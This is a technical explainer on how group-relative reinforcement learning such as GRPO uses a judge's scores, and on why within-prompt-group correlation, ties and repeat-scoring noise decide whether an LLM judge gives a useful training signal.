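# How reliably language-model judges rank rollouts of the same prompt, and why group-relative reinforcement learning depends on it

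## How group-relative training uses a judge's scores

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models and image generators. The model being trained produces several outputs for one prompt, and a program or another model scores each one. Training then makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Developers use these methods late in training, once a model can write fluent text or draw plausible images, to make its outputs more often correct or well made. When the scorer is an AI model, training works only as well as the scorer can distinguish better from worse outputs for the same prompt, which are often similar. It also matters whether the scorer would give the same output the same score twice.

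A rollout is one output from the model, such as a short answer, an image, or an agent's entire run of searches, tool calls and final report. The G rollouts that the model samples for one prompt form a prompt group. They differ because a language model draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, and an image generator starts from random noise.

### Where the reward comes from

For some prompts, a program can score the rollouts by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running submitted code against tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that outside such tasks the criteria are more varied and there is often no reference answer. For example, no test suite can settle whether a legal memo is well reasoned. Developers therefore use a judge, which is a language model or a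 vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) prompted to score or compare rollouts.

Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, trained its Thomson models partly this way. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for open-ended professional queries written by experts. The judge marks an answer from 1 to 7 on each of four to six criteria in a rubric, and the reward is the geometric mean of the marks on a scale from 0 to 1. Marks of 5, 5, 5, 5 and marks of 6, 6, 6, 2 both have an ordinary average of 5, but the geometric mean of the second set is only 4.56, so one serious weakness lowers the reward more than it would with an ordinary average. Separate yes-or-no checks handle outright failures, so an answer that is not a draft of the requested type of document gets zero, however good it is otherwise.

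In *Visual Jev Rewards*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to place people and objects from reference pictures into new scenes. In one of their two set-ups, the judge is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. It scores each image from 0 to 5 for following the instruction and from 0 to 5 for keeping the subjects consistent with the references, and the reward is the sum divided by ten. If the judge uses only whole numbers, the reward has eleven possible values, so at least two of the twelve images in each group must tie.

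Many judges score each rollout without seeing the others, which is called pointwise scoring. For example, *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses a judge prompt that requires whole-number scores from 0 to 10 and forbids ranking or comparing images. Other developers show the judge two or more rollouts at once.

### Prompted judges and learned reward models

A prompted judge writes its verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so the same rollout can get a 6 on one call and a 7 on the next. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how often judges contradict themselves, the language model Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers.

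Part of this variation comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random the judge's sampling is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, to running at temperature 0.7 instead of 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 made one judge fully repeatable but left most of the variation in another.

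A learned reward model is a network trained, typically on people's choices between outputs, to return a single number. It doesn't sample tokens, so it normally gives the same rollout the same score every time. Liu and colleagues consider this a limitation because scoring a rollout again adds no information, whereas a developer can combine several verdicts from a judge that writes text. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) combines two such reward models in training, one for aesthetic quality and one for how well the image matches the prompt. Consistent scores can still be wrong, since a reward model that prefers the wrong image will prefer it on every call.

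Some scorers share features of both kinds. In their other set-up, Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether the reference person is holding the reference dog. They take the probability the model assigns to "Yes" for each question, without having it write an answer, and average these probabilities. The scorer is built as a language model, but because it involves no sampling, it behaves like a learned reward model, and its fine-grained scores rarely tie.

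### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It originated in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, as a cheaper replacement for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both methods need a baseline, an estimate of how well the model ordinarily does on the prompt at hand, because a score of 6 is good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. For each prompt it goes as follows:

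1. The current model samples G rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. The scorer gives each rollout a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The outcome is the group-relative advantage.
5. It updates the model's weights so that the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage become more probable and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage pushes harder.

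With μ for the group's mean and σ for its standard deviation, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes a long report more or less likely as a whole, even if only one paragraph is bad. Two mechanisms limit the size of the update without changing the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single step, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

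*DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model as its scorer. The paper describes this as a natural fit for GRPO because developers usually train reward models on comparisons between outputs for the same question, and GRPO makes the same comparison. Training with GRPO raised accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Later variants mostly change other parts of the procedure. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Chen and colleagues used for Thomson, changes the correction for rollouts having come from a slightly older version of the model, applying it to the whole rollout instead of token by token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, still used the group's mean and standard deviation to compute the advantage. DAPO loosens the clipping on one side and replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but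 it also keeps the GRPO advantage, as Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. A few methods, including Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation.

### Four scores worked through

Suppose a judge scores four rollouts of one prompt out of 10 and gives A a 6, B a 2, C a 9 and D a 5. The mean is 5.5, so the scores differ from it by +0.5, −3.5, +3.5 and −0.5. The squares of these differences average 6.25, so the standard deviation is 2.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.2, −1.4, +1.4 and −0.2. Training therefore pushes the model towards C and away from B, and A and D have little effect.

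Now add 1 to every score, as a more lenient judge might, or double every score.

| Rollout | Score | Advantage | Score + 1 | Advantage | Score × 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +0.2 | 7 | +0.2 | 12 | +0.2 |
| B | 2 | −1.4 | 3 | −1.4 | 4 | −1.4 |
| C | 9 | +1.4 | 10 | +1.4 | 18 | +1.4 |
| D | 5 | −0.2 | 6 | −0.2 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 5.5 | | 6.5 | | 11 | |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | | 2.5 | | 5 | |

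*MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that replacing every reward r in a group with ar + b, where a is positive, leaves the advantages unchanged. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. *ViRA* (2026) shows that this holds even if a and b differ from one group to the next. A judge can therefore be harsh on one prompt and lenient on another, or use the full scale for one and a narrow band for another, without affecting the model being trained.

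Implementations vary slightly. The calculations in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G, and add 0.0001 to the denominator to prevent division by zero. For the four scores above, this shrinks all the advantages by the same factor, to about ±1.21 and ±0.17. Because of the added constant, doubling every score changes the advantages very slightly. The invariance to rescaling also applies only to the total reward. If a developer adds a judge's score to other rewards, rescaling the judge's score alone changes its weight relative to the others, and *MO-GRPO* shows that this can reverse which of two rollouts ranks higher.

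So the model learns only from score differences among rollouts of the same prompt. A group in which every rollout gets the same score contributes nothing, because the formula would divide zero by zero and GRPO by convention sets the advantages to zero, as *ExTra* (2026) explains. Such groups are common. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from a language model's success rates on about 215,000 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all right or all wrong.

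A judge provides no training signal when it gives every rollout in a group the same score. In one run reported in *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rated the quality of reasoning plans, and 573 of its 600 logged scores were the maximum. Most of those plans may have been decent, but a judge that gives nearly everything full marks adds almost nothing to the ranking within a group.

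Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps between scores as well as their scale. *ViRA* works through the case of a group of twelve in which eleven rollouts tie and one scores lower. However small the gap, the lower rollout gets an advantage of −3.32 and the others get about +0.30. A plainly wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1. A deduction of a tenth of a point can therefore push the model harder than a clear failure does, so a judge used in GRPO has to get fine distinctions right as well as obvious ones.

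### Three measures of agreement

Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with other scores for the same rollouts, such as an expert's or the judge's own from a second call. Suppose an expert scores the four rollouts out of 100, giving A 50, B 20, C 90 and D 60. The judge and the expert agree on the best and worst rollouts but disagree about the middle two. Three correlation coefficients are commonly used to measure this agreement. All range from −1 (exactly opposed) to 1 (full agreement), and values near 0 mean there is no consistent relation.

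Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Each set is standardised by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The two standardised scores for each rollout are then multiplied, and the correlation is the average of these products across rollouts. Within one group, the standardised scores are the GRPO advantages. The judge's are +0.2, −1.4, +1.4 and −0.2, and the expert's are −0.2, −1.4, +1.4 and +0.2, so the correlation is 0.96.

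Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. From worst to best, the judge ranks the rollouts B, D, A, C and the expert ranks them B, A, D, C, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.80.

Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order the opposite way, divided by the total number of pairs. Four rollouts make six pairs. The judge and the expert order five of them the same way and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

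All three values reflect the same disagreement over the order of A and D. It barely lowers Pearson because the judge scored the two only a point apart, and it would barely affect the GRPO update either, since both rollouts get advantages close to zero. The rank measures count it the same as any other swap of neighbours. Pearson is the closest to what the update uses, and Kendall is the easiest to read as a rate of correct comparisons.

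Ties need care when a judge uses a short scale. Spearman's coefficient gives tied rollouts the average of the ranks they span, and the usual version of Kendall's, tau-b, adjusts its denominator for ties. If a judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, all three coefficients are undefined, and an analyst who drops such groups without saying so will overstate how often the judge can separate rollouts.

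## Correlation within prompt groups and correlation over all prompts

The example above compared a judge with an expert on four rollouts of one prompt. A real test covers hundreds or thousands of prompts, and there are two common ways to combine the results. Pooled correlation is a single coefficient computed over every rollout of every prompt. Within-group correlation compares only rollouts of the same prompt, then combines the results across prompts. The two can differ greatly and even have opposite signs.

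### Splitting each score into two parts

Let S be the judge's score for rollout i of prompt p, and let O be a reference score for the same rollout, such as an expert's rating. Each is the sum of a group mean and a deviation from it:

$$S_{p,i} = \bar{S}_p + s_{p,i} \qquad O_{p,i} = \bar{O}_p + o_{p,i}$$

The group mean reflects whatever affects all rollouts of a prompt alike, such as the prompt's difficulty, while the deviation reflects how one rollout compares with the others. Pooled correlation is the correlation between S and O over the whole list. Within-group correlation, in its simplest form, is the correlation between the deviations s and o.

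The law of total covariance connects the two. It states that the covariance of two quantities (how far they rise and fall together) equals the covariance of their group means plus the average covariance inside the groups:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,O) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar{S}_p,\bar{O}_p) + \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(S,O \mid p)\right]$$

The first term measures agreement about which prompts have good rollouts, and the second measures agreement about which rollouts are good for their prompt. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so only the second term can affect the advantage.

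The same split works for correlations. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, derive it for medical data in which each patient has several measurements. In the terms used here, it becomes

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b_S\, b_O} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}$$

where b is the share of a score's variance that lies between prompts and r_between is the correlation of the group means. If 90% of the variance in both scores lies between prompts, the within-group correlation gets a weight of only 0.1.

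### A judge that gets every group backwards

Suppose three prompts have mean rollout qualities of 2, 5 and 8, and each prompt has three rollouts: one a point below its mean, one at the mean and one a point above. The table shows the scores of three imaginary judges.

| | True quality | Judge that reverses each group | Judge that reverses the prompts | Judge that grades on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
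| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Prompt 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Pooled correlation | | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.32 |
| Within-group correlation | | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge that reverses the order within each group gets every prompt's mean right. The group means have a variance of 6 and the deviations a variance of 2/3, so 90% of the variance lies between prompts. The formula gives an overall correlation of 1 × 0.9 + (−1) × 0.1 = 0.80, which many developers would accept as good agreement. In training, though, the worst rollout of every group would get an advantage of +1.22 and the best would get −1.22, so the model would learn to produce its worst outputs.

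The judge that reverses the prompts would fail any test based on pooled correlation, but it produces the same advantages as a perfect judge. So does the judge that gives every prompt the same average score. This second kind of mismatch is quite natural for learned reward models. If a developer trains one only on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt, adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt doesn't change the training loss, so the training doesn't determine the model's average score for each prompt.

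Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) produced this case artificially in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, a study of how to test automatic scorers of machine translation. They took human ratings of translations and, for each source sentence, added the same random amount to the ratings of all its translations. Pooled Pearson correlation with the original ratings fell, but every measure that compared only translations of the same sentence did not change.

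They also prove that the Pearson correlation of two lists equals the Pearson correlation of all the pairwise differences within those lists. Pooling 5,000 prompts with four rollouts each gives about 200 million pairs of rollouts, and only 30,000 of them share a prompt. Nearly all the differences in the calculation are therefore between rollouts that GRPO never compares.

### Scorers that never see the output

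Machine translation researchers have met this problem because they have many translations of each source sentence and many automatic scorers to choose from. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, trained a scorer that predicts translation quality from the source sentence alone. It therefore gives all translations of a sentence the same score and can't rank them.

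They added it to the 2023 round of an annual competition between translation scorers. On Chinese-to-English translation, it placed fourth by pooled correlation, ahead of several established scorers. When they grouped translations by source sentence before computing the correlation, it dropped to last, while GEMBA-MQM, a judge built on GPT-4, rose from seventh to joint first.

Their explanation is that some sentences are harder to translate than others, and a scorer trained to imitate human ratings can learn the signs of difficulty. For example, sentences full of names may tend to get worse translations. A scorer that gives lower scores to sentences with many names will then agree with human ratings across sentences, but this won't help it rank translations of the same sentence, which all contain the same names. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GEMBA-MQM gained from grouping because GPT-4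 had not been trained to imitate these ratings. If so, pooled correlation could also make reward models trained on absolute ratings look too good in comparisons with prompted judges.

Dilanni and Deutsch found the same on English-to-German data from 2024. The source-only scorer had a pooled correlation of 0.262 with human ratings and a within-group correlation of zero. BLEU, an old measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, had a lower pooled correlation of 0.149 but a within-group correlation of 0.196. A developer choosing between them by pooled correlation would pick the source-only scorer, which provides no training signal.

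### Landesberg's test of a GPT-5 judge

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem for language-model judges. It uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt has four answers. Two are separate samples from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with the same system prompt (its standing instructions), one is from that model with a different system prompt, and one is from the larger Llama-405B. The judge, GPT-5 at temperature 0, scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score from 0 to 1 included with the data.

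The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-group correlation was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.30. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. With these shares, the formula gives the within-group correlation a weight of about 0.22, so it contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The pooled correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. It would still have been about 0.41 if the judge had ranked answers within prompts at random, and about 0.63 if it had ranked them perfectly.

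Landesberg then measured how useful the scores were for best-of-4 selection, in which a developer generates four answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

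For example, if four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages about 0.74. A judge whose picks average about 0.78 recovers roughly a fifth of the gain from always picking the best answer. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

There is reason to expect recovery to be close to within-group correlation. Suppose quality within a group is normally distributed, and the judge's score is true quality plus independent random error. If score and quality have a correlation of ρ, an answer's expected quality is ρ times its score, with both in standard units. Picking the answer with the highest score therefore gains, on average, ρ times as much as picking the best answer, so recovery equals ρ. By this calculation, GPT-5 should have recovered 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall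 mainly to ties.

#### Ties and pairwise comparison

GPT-5 could use 101 scores but used only about 20. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in 16.1%. In a subsample of 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so the judge's choice was almost always a random pick among tied answers.

GPT-5 gave similar answers the same familiar score even though it had finer scores available, and this seems to be a larger problem than the coarse scale itself. In a simulation that held the amount of judge error fixed, moving from continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while moving to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. Landesberg also found no change in recovery after rounding the judge's scores to 20 levels, but this test could hardly have shown one because the scores had only about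 20 levels to begin with.

To find out whether it could distinguish the tied answers at all, Landesberg showed GPT-5 two answers together and asked which was better. This is pairwise comparison. On 7,000 pairs, the results against pointwise scoring were:

| | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
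| Recovery, choosing between two answers | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Pointwise scoring produced ties on 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one answer. Pairwise comparison picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the answers were close in quality and 94.1% when they were far apart. So GPT-5 often picked the better answer in a direct comparison even when its separate scores were tied. The overall figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one.

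Pairwise comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test. For groups of four answers, Landesberg had the judge compare every pair, which takes six calls instead of four, and combined the results. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge on 100 prompts, pairwise comparison recovered 12.3% of the gain and pointwise scoring recovered 26.2%, and pairwise comparison used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, they recovered 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. These samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery was nearly four times as high as in the main study, so the set-ups clearly differ in some way that matters. Still, the results make it hard to recommend pairwise comparison in general.

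#### Other judges and other answers

Landesberg repeated the pointwise test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-group correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
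| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The within-group correlation was lower than the pooled correlation for every judge, and recovery was always within about six percentage points of the within-group correlation. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five judges, did far better than the others. Stronger judges can evidently rank similar answers well, and all five are now old models, so the problem is probably smaller with a current frontier judge than the table suggests. However, many developers train with smaller, cheaper judges because they need so many scores.

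On a set of maths problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in the reference lay between prompts. The two correlations were closer together, at 0.38 and 0.30, as expected from the formula. Landesberg also tried calibration, which maps the judge's scores onto the reference scale with a curve that always rises. This raised pooled correlation by 23% on average but left recovery essentially unchanged, because such a curve can't change the order of any two answers.

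The results also depend on which answers are tested. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answer to each group, pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the original four answers. Measuring within groups does not remove this effect. A developer who wants to know how a judge will perform in training has to test it on rollouts from the model being trained.

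The study's main limitation here is that its groups combine two models and two sets of instructions. A GRPO group consists of samples from one model with one set of instructions, which may well be more alike. Landesberg ran one small pilot of that kind, with four samples from Llama-3.3-70B for each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. Pooled correlation was 0.70, within-group correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few prompts, but they suggest a larger gap between pooled and within-group correlation for such groups.

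The study also tested selection rather than training, and Landesberg presents the implication for reinforcement learning as an analogy. The analogy is reasonable because both uses depend on comparing answers to the same prompt, but they differ in how much a weak judge harms the result. Best-of-4 selection makes one decision per prompt, while training combines small updates from many thousands of groups. A judge with a within-group correlation of 0.27 may therefore be more useful in training than in selection, where recovery was 21.0%, provided that its errors are mostly random and don't all favour the same flaw. The reference scores also only approximate quality, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in those scores.

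### Computing within-group correlation

There are two main ways to compute the statistic. Landesberg centres the judge's scores and the reference scores by subtracting each group's mean, then computes a single Pearson correlation over all the deviations. The other way is to compute the statistic for each group and average the results. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with accuracy, Spearman and Kendall's tau-b for judges of research reports and other long documents.

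The methods weight groups differently. Suppose one group has true deviations of −4, 0 and +4, and the judge reproduces them exactly. Another has true deviations of −1, 0 and +1, and the judge reverses them. The per-group correlations are 1 and −1, so their average is 0. The correlation of the pooled centred scores is 30/34, or about 0.88, because the group with larger differences dominates it.

Both answers are valid, but they suit different algorithms. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so both groups contribute equally to the update and half of that contribution is in the wrong direction, which matches the average of 0. Dr. GRPO skips this step, so the group with larger differences contributes four times as much, and the centred correlation describes its updates better.

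Centring also gives steadier estimates. Dilanni and Deutsch propose a measure that takes all score differences between translations of the same sentence, pools them over sentences and computes one Pearson correlation. When every group has the same number of rollouts, this equals the correlation of centred scores. In their tests, the measure was more robust than the average of per-group correlations to random noise in the ratings, but less robust to a single extreme outlier. They point out that a group of translations that are perfect except for one trivial error can distort the average, because standardising turns that error into an extreme value. GRPO magnifies small deductions in the same way, so the average's sensitivity to them at least reflects a real weakness of the training method.

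#### Ties and groups with constant scores

Tau-b doesn't reward a judge for getting ties right. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example with six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six pairs wrong because it ranks the four equal translations. Their tau-b values are nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. *Ties Matter* recommends pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a scorer correctly orders or correctly ties, which is 0.93 for the first scorer and 0.60 for the second. This matters for training because a judge that invents differences between equally good rollouts pushes the model in arbitrary directions.

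Plain pairwise accuracy penalises learned reward models wherever the reference has ties, because the models almost never produce exact ties. Deutsch and colleagues treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which they choose to maximise agreement with the reference. Perrella and colleagues object to choosing it on the same data that the test uses. A developer can avoid this problem by fitting the threshold on a separate set of prompts.

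Most software omits groups with constant scores from the average without warning. Deutsch and colleagues showed that this can distort a comparison. When they rounded a scorer's output into a few wide bands, many difficult groups became constant and dropped out. The average tau-b, now taken over only the remaining groups, rose by a large margin, although rounding had only removed information.

If the reference scores in a group are constant, there is no order to find, and leaving the group out is reasonable. If only the judge's scores are constant, the judge has missed a real difference, and the group should count as zero. Centred scores handle this second case automatically, because such a group adds to the variance of the reference but not to the covariance. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, defines a useful companion measure, the share of prompts whose rewards vary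 at all. A within-group correlation of 0.6 means much less if the judge gives varied scores in only a third of groups.

When a developer multiplies a judge's score by another reward, it is easy to miss that the judge is giving every rollout the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* proves that the combined reward then ranks the rollouts exactly as the other reward would alone, so training may go well without any contribution from the judge.

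#### How many prompts a test needs

The correlation within a single prompt group is too noisy to interpret on its own. If the judge's scores are unrelated to quality, the coefficient for a group of G rollouts varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(G − 1). That is 0.58 for four rollouts, 0.38 for eight and 0.26 for sixteen. A judge that ranks four rollouts at random will get the whole order right in one group out of 24, on average.

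Averaging over M groups divides the standard deviation by √M. For groups of four, that gives about 0.12 with 24 prompts, 0.06 with 100 and under 0.01 with 5,000. Landesberg's figure of 0.29 from the 24-prompt pilot is therefore compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.5. With reference ratings for 400 rollouts, 100 groups of four give almost the same precision as 25 groups of sixteen (standard deviations of 0.058 and 0.052). The smaller groups are usually better because they cover four times as many prompts.

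Tu and colleagues warn that rank-based estimates also become unstable when groups are small. They address this with a statistical model that assumes the groups differ only by a shift, so each group's estimate can use data from the others. That assumption is questionable for a judge that uses a wide range of scores on some prompts and a narrow range on others.

Landesberg computes a confidence interval by resampling whole prompts. Each resample draws 5,000 prompts at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each prompt drawn. Landesberg computes the correlation for each of 1,000 resamples and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of results. Resampling single answers would treat answers to the same prompt as if they were independent. An analyst comparing two judges should use the same resampled prompts for both and look at the difference between their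 correlations, since a prompt that is hard for one judge is often hard for the other.

Within-group correlation is lower both when a judge is mistaken about which rollouts are better and when it scores the same rollout differently from call to call. Even when the correlation is well estimated, separating these two faults requires re-scoring the same rollouts.

### When pooled correlation is the right measure

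Some uses of a judge require comparing scores from different prompts. A developer might keep every output that scores above 7 for a training set, or track a deployed model's average score from month to month as users' questions change. Here the judge has to score a good answer to one prompt above a poor answer to another. Perrella and colleagues, who argue for grouping, accept that only ungrouped correlation tests this.

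Landesberg also considers pooled agreement often appropriate for comparing whole models, because a judge's random errors on single answers largely cancel in a model's average over thousands of prompts. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rely on the same reasoning in *GRRM*, a paper on reward models for translation. They found that DeepSeek-R1, scoring translations one at a time, ordered pairs from the same source sentence correctly only 51.7% of the time on average, compared with 40.0% for random guessing with ties allowed. On sentences full of idioms and slang, the figures were 47.2% and 44.7%. They still used one-at-a-time scoring to compare finished translation systems, because they argued that it remains reliable in the aggregate and that the judge in that case also had a human translation for comparison.

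When all the models answer the same prompts, system-level correlation is an even more direct measure. It averages each model's scores over all prompts and then correlates these averages with the models' reference averages. Differences in level between prompts cancel here too, because the models share the same prompts. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) ranked judges by system-level correlation on two sets of models and prompts and got very similar rankings. Ranking the judges by their agreement with people on single answers gave a substantially different order, so a developer can't infer how well a judge ranks models from how well it judges single answers, or the reverse.

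Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) make a statistical case for pooling in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. They applied twelve correlation measures to 32 automatic scorers on 30 sets of human ratings. Pooled Pearson correlation was the best at detecting differences between two scorers, and it gave the most stable ranking of scorers when they split the data randomly in half. These advantages are useful in a small test. But both checks assess only how precisely a measure separates scorers, and a scorer that uses only the source sentence can also have a precise and stable pooled correlation.

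## Measuring judge noise by scoring stored rollouts again

Re-scoring means sending the same stored rollouts to the same judge several times. It lets a developer separate the judge's random variation from its consistent mistakes without expert ratings.

Re-scoring gives estimates of two variances. Judge noise is the variance of a judge's scores when it scores the same unchanged rollout repeatedly. Within-group signal is the variance there would be among the average scores of one prompt's rollouts if the judge scored each rollout many times. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the square root of the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Signal measures only stable differences in scores, so a judge that always prefers longer answers also produces a large signal.

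### The protocol

1. Draw P prompts from the training set, sample N rollouts for each from the model in training, and save them all.
2. Fix the judge's configuration, including the model version, prompt, rubric, temperature, reasoning effort and number of items per call.
3. Score every rollout J times in separate calls. Turn off any cache of earlier responses, because it would return the first score again and make the noise look like zero.
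4. For each rollout, compute the variance of its J scores, dividing by J − 1. The average over all rollouts is the judge noise.
5. For each prompt, compute the variance of the rollouts' mean scores, dividing by N − 1, and average this over prompts.
6. Subtract the judge noise divided by J. What remains is the within-group signal.

The subtraction is necessary because a mean of a few scores still contains noise. Suppose a judge gives random scores and the developer scores each rollout twice. The rollouts' means will still differ, with a variance of half the judge noise, so a developer who skips step 6 will report an SNR of 0.71 for a judge with no signal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, makes the same correction when estimating how much language models differ in ability. It also explains that one score per item isn't enough, because real differences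 can't be distinguished from chance without repeats.

A moderately noisy judge needs only a few repeats, and a much noisier one needs more. If signal and noise are equal and roughly normal, three scorings per rollout give the best precision for a given total number of calls, though anything from two to five is nearly as good. *Rating Roulette* also tried up to five runs instead of three and found no significant change in its estimates of self-consistency. Scoring eight rollouts for each of 100 prompts twice takes 1,600 calls, which is few compared with a training run. The standard error for the share of within-group variance that is signal would be about 0.03. As with within-group correlation, resampling whole prompts gives a confidence interval.

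The estimated signal can be negative, and for a judge with no signal it will be negative about half the time. Rounding each prompt's negative estimate up to zero before averaging would bias the result upwards, so the developer should average first.

### The Thomson estimator

Chen and colleagues used re-scoring to choose judges for training the Thomson models. They wrote their estimator in terms of what training actually uses, the advantage from a single judge call per rollout. For each rollout, imagine drawing one of its J stored scores at random and then subtracting the mean of the scores drawn for its group. The expected variance of the results within a group has a closed form, so the developer doesn't have to make any random draws:

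$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{J-1}{J}\,s^2_{p,i} + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i}\left(\bar r_{p,i}-\bar r_p\right)^2\right]$$

Here s² is the variance of one rollout's J scores, r̄ with two subscripts is that rollout's mean score, and r̄ with one subscript is the mean for the whole group. The first term is the noise in a randomly drawn score and the second is the spread of the rollouts' means. Since a single score is the rollout's expected score plus independent noise, the total estimates signal plus noise. Dividing by the judge noise and subtracting 1 leaves the ratio of signal to noise:

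$$\widehat{\text{SNR}}^2 = \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

Both terms in the brackets are biased. The first is too small by 1/J of the judge noise, because J stored scores vary less around their own mean than around the true expected score. The second is too large by the same amount, because the means still contain noise. The errors cancel, and the result is algebraically the same as the subtraction in step 6.

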